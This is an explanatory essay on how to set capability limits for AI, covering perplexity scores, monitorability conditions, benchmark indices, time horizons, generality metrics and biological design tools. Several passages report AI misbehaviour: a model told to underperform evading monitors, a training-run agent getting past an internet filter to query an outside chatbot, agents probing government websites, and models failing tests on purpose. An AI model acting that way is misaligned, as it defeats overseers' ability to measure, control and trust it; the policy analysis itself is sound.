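Two developers can get different scores for equally good models. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* explains that scores are comparable only if the models use the same test text and the same tokenization (the way text is cut into tokens). Suppose two models predict a text equally well, with an average error of 0.25 bits per byte, but one uses tokens that average four bytes and the other uses tokens that average five. Their log-perplexities will be 0.69 and 0.87, because each longer token contains more to predict. That difference is larger than the one between GPT-4 and the model that began solving open mathematical problems.

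Suleyman suggests that developers may have to report bits per byte, which does not depend on how a tokenizer splits the text. Microsoft avoided the problem because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test text. OpenAI's own past scores may have the same problem. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that they are not corrected for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, the scores understate the later models' capability, which might explain part of the flat stretch after GPT-4. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole graph may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out data is small.

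The choice of test text is a separate problem. Pachocki acknowledges that code is a poor test of early models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. Similarly, another company's model trained mainly on scientific papers might score badly on code and still be dangerous in biology. This is one reason to prefer a capability profile, which sets a level for each of several abilities, over a single number. According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind also object that low perplexity does not prove accuracy. A model gets a better score if it predicts a common mistake because people often write it.

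A common test text would have to stay secret, because a company could otherwise train on it and improve its score without improving its model much. An independent body could hold the text and run each developer's base model on it, but it would need access inside the company to check that it had received the right model. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) that developers have let outside evaluators in but have not given them all the promised access, partly to protect intellectual property.

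Even with a perfect common test, equal improvements in the score would not mean equal improvements in the model. No model can reach 0, because some choices in any text are unpredictable, such as what a programmer names a variable. Nobody knows the minimum possible score. If it were 0.60, a move from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the error a model could still avoid. If it were 0.30, the same move would remove 13%. Pachocki expects small gains near the minimum to bring larger leaps in intelligence, so each new limit would have to be closer to the last. Developers would have to decide how far apart to set the limits without knowing how close they were to the minimum.

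### Monitorability as the condition for going on

Altman and Brockman chose monitorability because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder still between scores of 0.68 and 0.70. Today's main alignment checks would become less reliable, and models would more often recognise that they were being tested or trained.

OpenAI has not said how monitorable a model must be. One test could be to instruct a model to do something forbidden and conceal it, then count how often the monitors catch it while keeping false alarms below a fixed rate. A developer would need 299 attempts without a miss to be 95% confident that its monitors miss fewer than 1%. OpenAI's present monitors would probably do poorly on this test, because when OpenAI told Astra to underperform, it was able to do so undetected.

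Passing the test would be good evidence about the tested model but weaker evidence about the next one. A developer has to meet the condition before it trains a model beyond the limit, so it can only test its monitors on models less capable than the ones it wants permission to build. This gap in capability is smaller if the limits are close together and the developer repeats the test after each one. Large steps between limits would require confidence that monitoring methods will keep working on models that haven't been built yet, which is hard to justify when OpenAI has so far found that these methods get worse.

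The two texts also differ on who has to meet the condition for lifting the limit. Pachocki's milestone concerns what the field as a whole can do, and his example is the development of a new kind of monitor. On that reading, one company's invention would release every other company from the limit, including any that had not installed the monitor. Altman and Brockman want a demonstration that sufficient safeguards are in place, which sounds more like a duty on each developer and would therefore be safer. A common test would still have to allow for different designs, since a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning is of little use if the model does much of its reasoning internally.

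### Two other measures of general capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The index uses the finished models' answers, so it reflects gains from reasoning. It rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5, while OpenAI's perplexity score hardly changed.

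The index would also have problems as a limit. It measures only the abilities its benchmarks test, and Epoch needs harder benchmarks once models solve the old ones. Its past scores can also change. Epoch gave OpenAI's o1 model 142.3 in one edition of its table and 142.7 in a later one. That difference hardly matters to a researcher studying trends, but with a limit of 142.5, o1 would have become illegal between editions even though nobody had altered it.

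METR estimates a model's time horizon by timing skilled people on a set of tasks and finding the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon completes about half the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. Time horizon is a more natural way than perplexity to express Altman and Brockman's limit relative to people, and it includes any gains from reasoning and tools.

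A LessWrong forum post, *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, proposes a limit of this kind. It criticises OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement as too permissive and impossible to measure. Developers would instead halt when a model's 50% time horizon passed two months, as determined by an independent body.

A time horizon of two working months, or about 330 hours, would be hard to measure. METR warned in May 2026 that its values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Measuring a horizon some twenty times longer would require new tasks, and someone would have to pay skilled people to spend months on each one to find out how long it takes. There may be little time to do this. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026. If the true figure was 16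 hours and it doubles every four months, as Anthropic estimated in June, models will pass two months in the late summer of 2027, or sooner if the true figure was higher.

| Measure | Progress it registers | Progress it misses | Main difficulty as a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-perplexity | Better pretraining, through compute, data or algorithms | Reasoning, tools and most later training | Different tokenizers and test texts; unknown floor |
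| Epoch Capabilities Index | Anything that raises benchmark scores | Abilities that no benchmark covers | Benchmarks that models have already solved; revised scores |
| METR's time horizon | Longer independent work, including with reasoning and tools | Abilities outside its tasks, which are mostly in software | Very long tasks are slow and expensive to build |

A model could also deliberately fail benchmark questions or METR's tasks. That is less of a worry with log-perplexity, because the tester scores the probability the model gives to every token, usually before the model has learned to pursue goals. The measures therefore work best together. Developers could use the perplexity score as an early warning during training, then measure the finished model's time horizon. They would have to stop if either measure passed its limit. If the rule required both to pass, a developer could avoid it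 by keeping one within its limit.

### Pauses without a common limit

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed their work in the autumn of 2026 without any shared threshold. The Press Trust of India reported at the time that an agent in an OpenAI training run had got past a filter on its internet access on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Altman and Brockman say the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites.

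Whichever account is right, OpenAI stopped because of what its agents had done. A perplexity limit would have prompted a pause only if the models had also reached the agreed score. Altman and Brockman instead conclude that a more careful company can fall behind a less careful one, because OpenAI makes such decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks as a precaution, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the company's alignment work (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It also moved dozens of technical staff to safety work, with more than 100 to follow. Its chief executive calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants developers to slow down enough to proceed safely (Amodei, 2026, *We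 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic now assesses the monitorability of significant new algorithms before using them in training. This check resembles OpenAI's condition, but it applies to a change in method instead of a score.

Amodei described six weeks as very substantial when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Both may be right, because Anthropic could lose six weeks on one product while its research continues at a smaller scale, so that later models arrive almost as early as they would have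 otherwise.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. The commentator believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

Anthropic will also try a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that requires a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects that even the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks, several times the effect of the delayed training run. Such a wait slows the feedback that worries Pachocki and needs no perplexity score, but someone must still decide which models are capable enough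 for it to apply.

Like OpenAI, Amodei would limit AI models by their capability. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and he prefers this to caps on compute. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and he suggests no values. Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies spend on AI research, because nobody can yet settle disputes over whether safeguards are sufficient. A cap avoids those disputes, but regulators would have to separate research from other uses of the same chips.

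Reactions to the score itself were fairly positive despite its faults. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits on, and hoped other companies would publish theirs. Microsoft did, and Suleyman promised to continue. Mowshowitz urged Anthropic and Google to do the same, even if outsiders could at first compare only models from the same company. He says Anthropic prefers tests of specific capabilities but has not named an alternative measure. He also thinks securities law may prevent the company from publishing such figures until 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock market listing ends.

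## Measuring ability and danger in narrow systems

Systems that don't predict text, such as chess engines and programs that predict the shapes of proteins, have no log-perplexity on code, so OpenAI's proposed limit would leave them out. A few narrow systems could help someone do serious harm, yet they score very low on most measures of general capability.

### An intelligence score for a chess engine

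Suppose a test of AI covers 100 kinds of task and gives a system one point for each kind it does as well as a skilled person. A chess engine that beats every grandmaster gets one point if chess is on the list and none if it isn't. If the test's author counted openings, endgames and chess puzzles separately, the engine would get three points without playing any better. It couldn't attempt most of the other tasks, because it can only read chess positions and choose moves. Its skill at chess also wouldn't predict how well it would do at anything else. A programmer would have to rebuild it before it could play draughts, which a human grandmaster could learn in an afternoon.

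The chess engine also scores low under the best-known definitions of intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed some 70 definitions into one: an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" (quoted in Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025, *On the Measure of a Model*). Chess is one environment among a vast number, so the engine scores close to zero, and a much stronger engine would score almost the same.

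*Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021) reports that François Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. On this definition, skill at chess does not by itself count as intelligence. An engine whose programmers wrote its rules for judging positions never acquired a skill, and one that taught itself over millions of games learned very inefficiently. The learning program that produced the second engine might rate somewhat higher if it could also learn Go.

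Both definitions give sensible results for intelligence, but we can learn almost nothing from them about how well the engine plays chess or whether some other narrow system is dangerous.

Making a general score stricter only lowers a narrow system's result. Hendrycks and colleagues graded models in ten areas of human ability, such as mathematics and long-term memory, and took the plain average, which gave GPT-5 58%. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a plain average lets strengths make up for the complete absence of an ability, such as storing long-term memories, for which GPT-5 scored zero. Under Fourati's family of averages, which increasingly penalise imbalance, GPT-5's score fell to 24%. A system with 100% in one area and zero in the other nine would get 10% from the plain average and 1% from one of Fourati's milder averages. This penalty is fair when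 measuring generality, but it makes the score a bad measure of danger if the system's one area of ability is dangerous.

### Separating capability from generality

José Hernández-Orallo, who studies the evaluation of AI at the Universitat Politècnica de València, has proposed measuring how much a system can do separately from how evenly it can do it. In the version set out by Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, testers begin by giving every task a difficulty, h. They then record the share of tasks the system solves at each difficulty, ψ(h). Capability is the area under that curve:

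Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh.

For generality they also need a quantity that gives more weight to successes on harder tasks:

M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh.

The spread is S = √(2M − Ψ²), and generality is 1/S. If a system solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it, 2M equals Ψ², so the spread is zero and generality is infinite. If a system solves hard tasks while failing easier ones, M is higher for the same capability, so the spread grows and generality falls.

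For example, a test might cover ten kinds of task, each with problems spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 10. Each of the three systems in the table solves a fifth of the problems.

| System | What it solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | All ten kinds up to difficulty 2, and nothing harder | 2 | 0 | Infinite |
| Mostly even | Everything up to difficulty 1, and half of all problems from 1 to 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
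| Specialist | Two of the ten kinds at every difficulty, and nothing else | 2 | 4 | 0.25 |

For the specialist, ψ is 0.2 from 0 to 10, so Ψ = 2, M = 0.2 × 50 = 10 and S = √(20 − 4) = 4. An office that wants help with many kinds of simple jobs should choose the even system. A safety tester should worry more about the specialist, the only one that can solve the hardest problems in any field. The tester could not detect this difference from average success or capability, because both are the same for all three systems.

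Evenness across tasks is hard to judge from scores alone because tasks differ in difficulty. In the researchers' example, two agents both average 0.625 over six tasks. The first gets a reasonable score on every task and the second fails two completely, so the first seems more general. By the formula, however, the second is more general, because it does well on easy problems of every type and falls off sharply on harder ones, whereas the first fails every problem of one type, including the easy ones.

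The researchers applied the measure to people, animals and machines. In one experiment, 48 people and 12 computer systems had to complete series of letters. Two programs built to look for arithmetic progressions had high capability but lower generality than most of the people. They solved some hard series that followed the pattern they were built for but failed simple ones that followed other patterns. In a maze test with 496 participants, the correlation between capability and generality was only 0.03, so one was almost no help in predicting the other.

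A tester still can't tell from a system's generality where its strengths lie. A system that solved a random fifth of the problems at every difficulty would get the same figures as the specialist in the table. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), an earlier paper on the metric, acknowledges that two systems with the same generality can behave very differently. The result also depends on how testers define difficulty. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs for classifying iris flowers, the most capable was a neural network under one definition of difficulty and a much simpler statistical method under another. A regulator using these measures would first have to choose a scale of difficulty, which developers would have a strong incentive to dispute.

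### Demand scales and capability profiles

A capability profile, which gives a separate level for each ability, avoids some of these problems. The most thorough attempt at one so far is *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo. *Nature* published a version in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*, but the figures that follow are from the 2025 preprint.

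The researchers wrote 18 scales for rating what a task demands. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, understanding text, and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences and of everyday life. The last two cover how unusual the task is and how long it takes, which can make a task harder without requiring any new ability. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, with a written description and three examples for every level. For example, a puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate measure, unguessability, is how hard the answer is to get by luck.

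They then collected 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks and had GPT-4o rate every question on all 18 scales, producing 289,944 ratings. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample and agreed on a consensus. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the consensus at 0.86 on average, where 1 would be perfect. That is good agreement, but the panel was small, and any weakness that GPT-4o shares with the models being tested would also affect its ratings.

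The ratings showed that several benchmarks don't measure what their names suggest. A civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning also makes substantial demands on most of the other scales. A model could therefore fail it for lack of knowledge, and a tester who saw only the score would wrongly attribute the failure to poor reasoning.

The researchers calculate a model's ability on one scale from how often it succeeds at each level of demand. At level 3 of natural science knowledge, for instance, they use only questions on which no other demand is higher than 3, so that failures are more likely to come from a lack of that knowledge. They fit a falling S-shaped curve to the success rates, and the model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. On 3,785 questions, Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and got 62% of the answers right. If the test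 had contained far more level 5 questions, that percentage would have dropped below 40%, but the ability would have stayed at 4.3 because the success rate at each level would have been the same.

The study covered 15 models from three families: six from OpenAI (from the old Babbage-002 to o1), five of Meta's Llama models, and four small models that DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1. Their overall success rates ran from 10% for Babbage-002 to 84% for o1. A model's knowledge depended mostly on its size. Training in step-by-step reasoning raised logical and quantitative ability even in small models. It seemed to help with understanding other minds too, but only about 300 questions tested that.

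A user can compare a system's profile with the demands of a new task. In the researchers' example, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is two levels too low. For more exact predictions, the researchers trained a small statistical program for each model to estimate the chance of success from a question's 18 demands and its unguessability.

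They judged these predictions by how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. On new questions from familiar tasks, the average score was 0.84, the same as for a language model they had fine-tuned to make the predictions. On tasks held out of the training data, it was 0.81, against 0.79 for the fine-tuned model. On held-out benchmarks, it fell to 0.75. The estimated chances were also close to the actual success rates, differing by about 1, 2 and 4 percentage points in the three tests.

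Those results are strong for a method that reduces each question to 19 numbers, but they are weaker where a regulator would most need them. On unfamiliar benchmarks, scores fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models, which now include all the leading models, and by at most 0.06 for the others. The researchers attributed part of the drop to a shortage of very hard questions, since the best models still succeeded fairly often at level 5. Models have improved much since o1, so the shortage must be worse now. A later study in the same tradition, *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), assembled 19,535 questions and found none that reached level 5 on any of its eight dimensions.

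Two other follow-ups extend the method in ways relevant to thresholds. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) estimates what share of the world's population could answer each question and converts that share into a level, which would help in setting limits relative to human ability. The estimates rely partly on a language model, so they need to be checked against real people. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) adds measures of what a system tends to do, which capability levels don't measure.

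The existing questions are of little use for narrow systems because they are all text. The method is more promising. Zhou and colleagues calculate each model's abilities from its own answers alone, which suits a system that has few similar systems to compare it with. Experts could write a scale for a single field and test a narrow system on it. They would have to supply the levels and examples themselves, and for a dangerous field they might have to keep them secret.

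### Whether language models share one general factor

A single score for general capability, such as a perplexity score, works best if a model's abilities rise and fall together, as people's mostly do. Charles Spearman found over a century ago that people who did well on some mental tests usually did well on others, and he attributed the pattern to a general factor, g. Researchers have looked for a similar factor in language models using factor analysis, which explains many correlated scores by a few underlying quantities. Some found one dominant factor and others found several.

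Zhou and colleagues think this disagreement comes from the method. Factor analysis describes how the members of a population differ, and the population of AI models changes so fast that studies a few months apart produced different factors. A sample of chatbots of every size would probably yield one strong factor, because large models beat small ones at nearly everything. Adding a few dozen chess engines and protein predictors would weaken that factor, even though none of the chatbots had changed.

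The profiles of the 15 models support both sides to some extent. The oldest models were weakest overall and o1 was among the strongest, as a general factor would predict. Among the models in between, a small distilled model could reason better than a large older one but know much less, and no single number could represent both facts. A general factor is good enough for a rough comparison of models built in similar ways, but it becomes unreliable when a new training method improves some abilities but not others.

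A general factor across a population is different from generality in an individual. In the maze experiment, no single factor explained more than about 12% of the differences between participants, yet some participants were very general in Hernández-Orallo's sense.

Dhar and colleagues conclude that evaluators should measure generality instead of intelligence. In their view, intelligence tests for AI combine three assumptions: that a system should do well at many tasks, that a fixed set of tasks can represent all the others, and that a real underlying property, intelligence, explains success. They keep only the first assumption. As evidence, they show that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles inspired by Chollet's definition, did not always rank higher when people compared how the models answered ordinary requests.

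One paper defines generality as a model's expected performance over the whole range of tasks it might face. It also extends a result from learning theory to argue that evaluating a model on n tasks instead of one tightens the bound on its error on related new tasks by a factor of about √n, or about ten times for 100 tasks.

Their advice makes sense for someone choosing a general assistant, because it ties the score to the work people want done. But it still partly assumes that the tasks are representative. Somebody has to decide which tasks to sample and how much weight each gets, and the √n result applies only to new tasks from the same range. Dhar and colleagues also concede that an average is not enough, because two models with the same average can fail on completely different tasks. The larger problem for safety is that a system can be dangerous with almost no generality.

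### Biological design tools

Biological design tools are the clearest case. These AI models are trained on large amounts of biological data, such as DNA and protein sequences, to predict how living things work or to design new biological molecules. Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, describe them as "narrow but highly capable". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a survey of British policy options, notes that scientists already use them in vaccine development and cancer research. They could also help somebody design a more harmful pathogen.

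Company thresholds based on how much an AI system helps novices do not fit these tools well, because a design tool produces specialised output that mostly helps people who already know how to use it. A chatbot, by contrast, can explain a procedure to a beginner.

The US executive order that introduced the compute threshold of 10^26 operations set a lower one, 10^23, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. A lower figure was reasonable because most of a general model's training is on material unrelated to biology. The biological threshold lapsed when President Trump rescinded the order, and the California and New York laws have no equivalent.

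Evo 2, a model of DNA that the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, shows how much difference this makes. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion DNA bases. By the usual estimate, the training took

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations.

Evo 2's training compute is 22 times the old biological threshold, but only 2% of the general American threshold and 22% of the European one. Evo 2 also may not count as a general-purpose model in Europe, since the Commission's indicative test covers models that generate text, speech, images or video.

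The biological threshold also had gaps. It covered only models trained "primarily" on biological data, so a developer that mixed a large biological dataset into an even larger collection of ordinary text would have faced the higher threshold instead. It also didn't depend on what kind of biology the model had learned, so it would have covered a large model of plant genes but might not have covered a small model trained on dangerous viruses.

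Evo 2's developers tried to limit the danger by training it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals and plants. The resulting model performed poorly on those viruses. The exclusion is a real safeguard when people use the model as released, but it is weaker evidence that the model lacks the underlying ability. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, argue that a test score always reflects both a system's capacity and its exposure to the material, and that the score alone can't separate the two. Evo 2's low scores on the excluded viruses may reflect only a lack of exposure, and because its weights are public, other people can train it further. The exclusion also makes the model less useful to scientists who study these viruses to treat the diseases they cause.

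### Rating tools by their potential for misuse

A more direct approach is to rate each tool by how much it could help someone cause harm. The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, did this in their Global Risk Index. According to *BioTIER* (2026), the index rates tools on their capabilities, potential for misuse, accessibility and technological maturity, but not on training compute.

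The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. The index examined 57 of the most advanced. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that it rated 13 of them Red, for high concern, and 15 Amber, meaning that each needs its own follow-up assessment. Eight of the 13 Red tools were fully open source. Because the 57 were chosen for being advanced, the share of Red tools among all 1,107 is probably lower than the 23% in this group.

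A Red rating is closer to a judgement of risk than to a capability threshold, because it depends partly on who can get the tool. If a developer withdrew an open tool and offered it only to approved laboratories, its rating could fall even though its abilities stayed the same. Taking access into account is useful to a government deciding which tools need attention, but it means that a lower rating does not necessarily mean the tool can do less.

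Few developers have taken such steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. Some developers restrict access. Google DeepMind, for example, lets only selected researchers use AlphaProteo, its tool for designing proteins. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has published a framework for managed access in which developers would set risk levels, vary access by user, and check that users are legitimate. *From Turing to Tomorrow* describes a lighter option for the UK, in which the government would start with assessments based on published research and voluntary guidelines written with industry.

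Any fixed list of ratings goes out of date quickly, so RAND is building an observatory that will search for new tools, use a language model to screen their technical descriptions, and pass the worrying ones to experts. Governments that RAND trusts will see detailed assessments, and everyone else will see summaries. A separate calculator will let developers estimate the risk of their own tools, though RAND says the result won't be a safety certificate. The screening will depend on what developers write about their tools, so it could miss a tool with a vague description or one whose maker has not noticed a dangerous use.

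### Whether specialised systems are safer

The dangers of biological tools complicate an otherwise good argument for building narrow systems instead of general ones. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, call a system general if outside users can ask it to do many different tasks. They complain that the EU's AI Act restricts some specialised models more heavily than general ones, which they compare to giving a family doctor more freedom than an eye surgeon to operate on eyes.

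Part of their case is that general models are harder to secure. Developers train these models on huge, mixed collections of web data, in which private or malicious material is hard to find. Models with more parameters are harder to protect against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. Models that accept long and varied input give an attacker more ways to get past the models' refusals.

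The rest of the case comes from software engineering, where programmers divide complex software into modules with clearly defined jobs so that they can test each one alone. The researchers' example is SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint. It does only that, so experts have been able to study it thoroughly, and much of the world's software depends on it. A module with one job also needs few permissions. A model that only translates text doesn't need access to the internet or the user's files, so an attacker who takes control of it gains little.

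El-Mhamdi and colleagues see no reason to think that narrow work harms software, though it can make people bored and ill. Stein's paradox, a statistical result, is a stronger objection to narrow systems. It implies that a system that learns from several sets of data together can make smaller errors overall than separate systems that each learn from one. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that this objection leaves out the extra computation and depends on all the data being safe to learn from. They also admit that some jobs, such as translation or drafting emails, are too hard to specify precisely for anyone to prove that a system does them correctly.

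The security argument is mostly about protecting a system and its users from attackers, so it applies much less when the user is the attacker. Someone who wants to misuse an open biological tool doesn't have to get past refusals or break into anything, because the dangerous use may be the tool's ordinary function applied to a harmful target. A narrow tool is easier to test than a general model, which helps its developer discover the danger, but its narrowness doesn't remove it.

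Narrow tools can also become parts of a general system. El-Mhamdi and colleagues themselves point out that any general capability is, in principle, a combination of specialised operations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) considers the risk when AI agents use biological tools. These agents can plan and carry out long tasks with other software. An agent could supply expertise that the user lacks and use the tool for biological design, where its own skill is limited. Together, the agent and the tool might pass a threshold that neither passes alone. The Forum sets aside many tools with defensive or purely analytic uses, such as quality control, because they contribute little to this risk.

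Testers can look for the effect by giving an agent the same harmless design problems with and without the tool. ABLE, a benchmark that *BioTIER* describes, already tests how well language models use tools for protein design. The agent's developer is best placed to run such tests before release because it can try its model with the tools that RAND rated Red. A tool's maker can't know which agents people will later connect to it.

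## Proposals for AI tools that work as part of a person's thinking

A person who thinks with an AI system can do things that neither could do alone, much like an agent with a biological design tool. Some researchers think a safer way to benefit from AI is to build systems for people to think with, and leave the goals and decisions to the people. Versions of this idea include AI extenders, proposed in 2019, and cyborgism and cognitive emulation, both proposed in 2023.

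### AI extenders and the extended mind

*AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold, 2019) applies to AI the philosophical claim that some of a person's thinking happens outside the brain. Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who made the claim popular in 1998, argued that if a notebook does the same job for someone as a memory in the brain, we should treat the two alike. The notebook has to be always at hand, easy to use and reliable, as the brain usually is. Their claim is stronger than saying that people depend on tools. A mathematician needs paper to solve a long equation, but on this view the paper is also part of the thinking that solves it.

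The comparison with the brain works only for tools that do something a brain could do. An AI system might find categories in data that no person would have found, and the original argument doesn't cover that case. Hernández-Orallo and Vold acknowledge this limitation and, citing other philosophers' arguments, assume that tools can also extend the mind with new abilities.

Their definition can be used without settling the philosophy. A cognitive extender is something outside the body that improves a person's thinking while they use it, and when they stop, they lose all of that improvement or more. Suppose someone scores 60 on a reasoning test before using an AI tool, and 80 with the tool after months of use. If they then score 60 without it, the tool was an extender. If they score 50, it was still an extender, but they have also lost skill. If they score 75, they have learned most of what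 the tool does and no longer need it much.

Hernández-Orallo and Vold place AI systems on a range from those that do a task for a person to those that teach the person to do it, with extenders in the middle. Their main example is translation.

| | How a person uses an AI translator | What the person can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Externalised | Hands over a whole novel and collects the result | The same as before |
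| Extended | Works through the text with it, choosing what to delegate and correcting its mistakes | The same as before, or less |
| Internalised | Studies its translations and learns its techniques | More than before |

Someone who knows a little of both languages can translate better with the system than either could alone, because the person can spot some of the system's failures. The same software could appear in any row of the table, so testing only the software can't show whether it is an extender.

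"AI Extenders" lists 14 abilities that AI could extend, from memory and navigation to understanding what other people believe and want. Unlike a notebook, an AI extender can learn about its user. For example, it might detect that a person often uses a certain word just before a convincing argument, and suggest that word while they write.

Relying closely on an extender also brings risks. People may lose skills, and a company that studies its users to improve their thinking could use the same knowledge to watch or manipulate them. Taking an extender away from someone who can no longer pay for it might be more like injuring them than cancelling a subscription. Schools and employers would have to decide whether to examine people with or without their extenders. Hernández-Orallo and Vold advise regulators to certify an extender for many kinds of user, and to look most closely at what happens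 when it changes or stops working. Company capability thresholds do not cover such changes and failures, since they concern what a system can do while it is running.

Their suggestion that users may not need an explanation of how an extender works is less convincing. They reason that nobody has to explain a pen or a keyboard to the person using it. But a person can see at once when a pen has failed, whereas a wrong diagnosis can look exactly like a right one.

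### Responsibility for what a person does with a tool

If a doctor misses a disease while using a diagnosis system, the extended-mind claim seems to put the blame on the doctor, because the system is part of how the doctor thinks. Hernández-Orallo and Vold expect this to suit developers, whose software licences usually make the user responsible already. They also note that where the law forbids an autonomous system from doing a job, a company could exploit the claim by hiring a person who does little more than pass on the system's decisions. The company would appear to comply with the law, and the employee would take the blame.

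It would be fairer to hold responsible whoever could have prevented the mistake. If the system overlooks a fracture that any doctor would notice on the scan, the doctor should have caught it. If it misreads a pattern too faint for any doctor to see, only the developer could have found the fault, by testing the system. The developer should therefore bear more of the responsibility the further the tool's ability exceeds its user's, however closely the user and the tool work together.

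This approach is hard to apply because a developer may not understand the system well enough to have prevented the harm. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) compares two versions of a social network's recommendation software. If a programmer had written a line of code that made an ethnic minority's posts less popular, a court could identify the line, its author and the managers who approved it. If the software had learned to do the same from data, the company could blame the algorithm. Leahy and Alfour conclude that complexity protects people from accountability. A court could remove that protection by holding a company responsible for releasing a system it did not understand.

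### Cyborgism

*Cyborgism* (Kees and Janus, 2023) proposed a way to speed up alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. People would do the research themselves with a language model that has no goals of its own, instead of automating it as many researchers hoped to do. Kees and Janus called the combination of person and model a cyborg.

They meant a base model, which has only learned to predict text. It continues any document in kind, whether a proof or a ghost story. Developers usually train such a model further so that it follows instructions and behaves consistently. According to *The Compleat Cybornaut*, a guide from the same year, people who worked this way often strongly preferred base models, which were harder to control but more creative and flexible.

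Kees and Janus thought this safer than building automated researchers because the models of the time did not reliably pursue a goal, keep track of a long task or their present situation, or behave consistently. Anyone building an automated researcher would have to add these qualities, and a system that had them all might be able to take control away from people. An automated researcher would also be of little use until it had most of them, so it would become dangerous soon after it became useful. In a cyborg, the person supplies the missing qualities, so the model can be useful much earlier.

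A person can benefit from a model's inconsistency. If a model produced a good idea in one of every 20 attempts on average, a system that acted on its first idea would fail 95% of the time, but a person who read 20 attempts would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of finding at least one good idea, provided that they could recognise it.

Janus built a program called Loom for this kind of work. It shows several of a language model's continuations of a text as branches of a tree. The user follows a promising branch, cuts off the bad ones, and can go back to any earlier point to try again. With practice, the user learns what the model tends to do.

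Kees and Janus admit that the plan could fail in three ways. One is that it might not help much, since most of the evidence was anecdotal. Janus had used GPT-3 intensively for about six months and found that it did little to help directly with alignment research, though it was very helpful for learning how such models behave.

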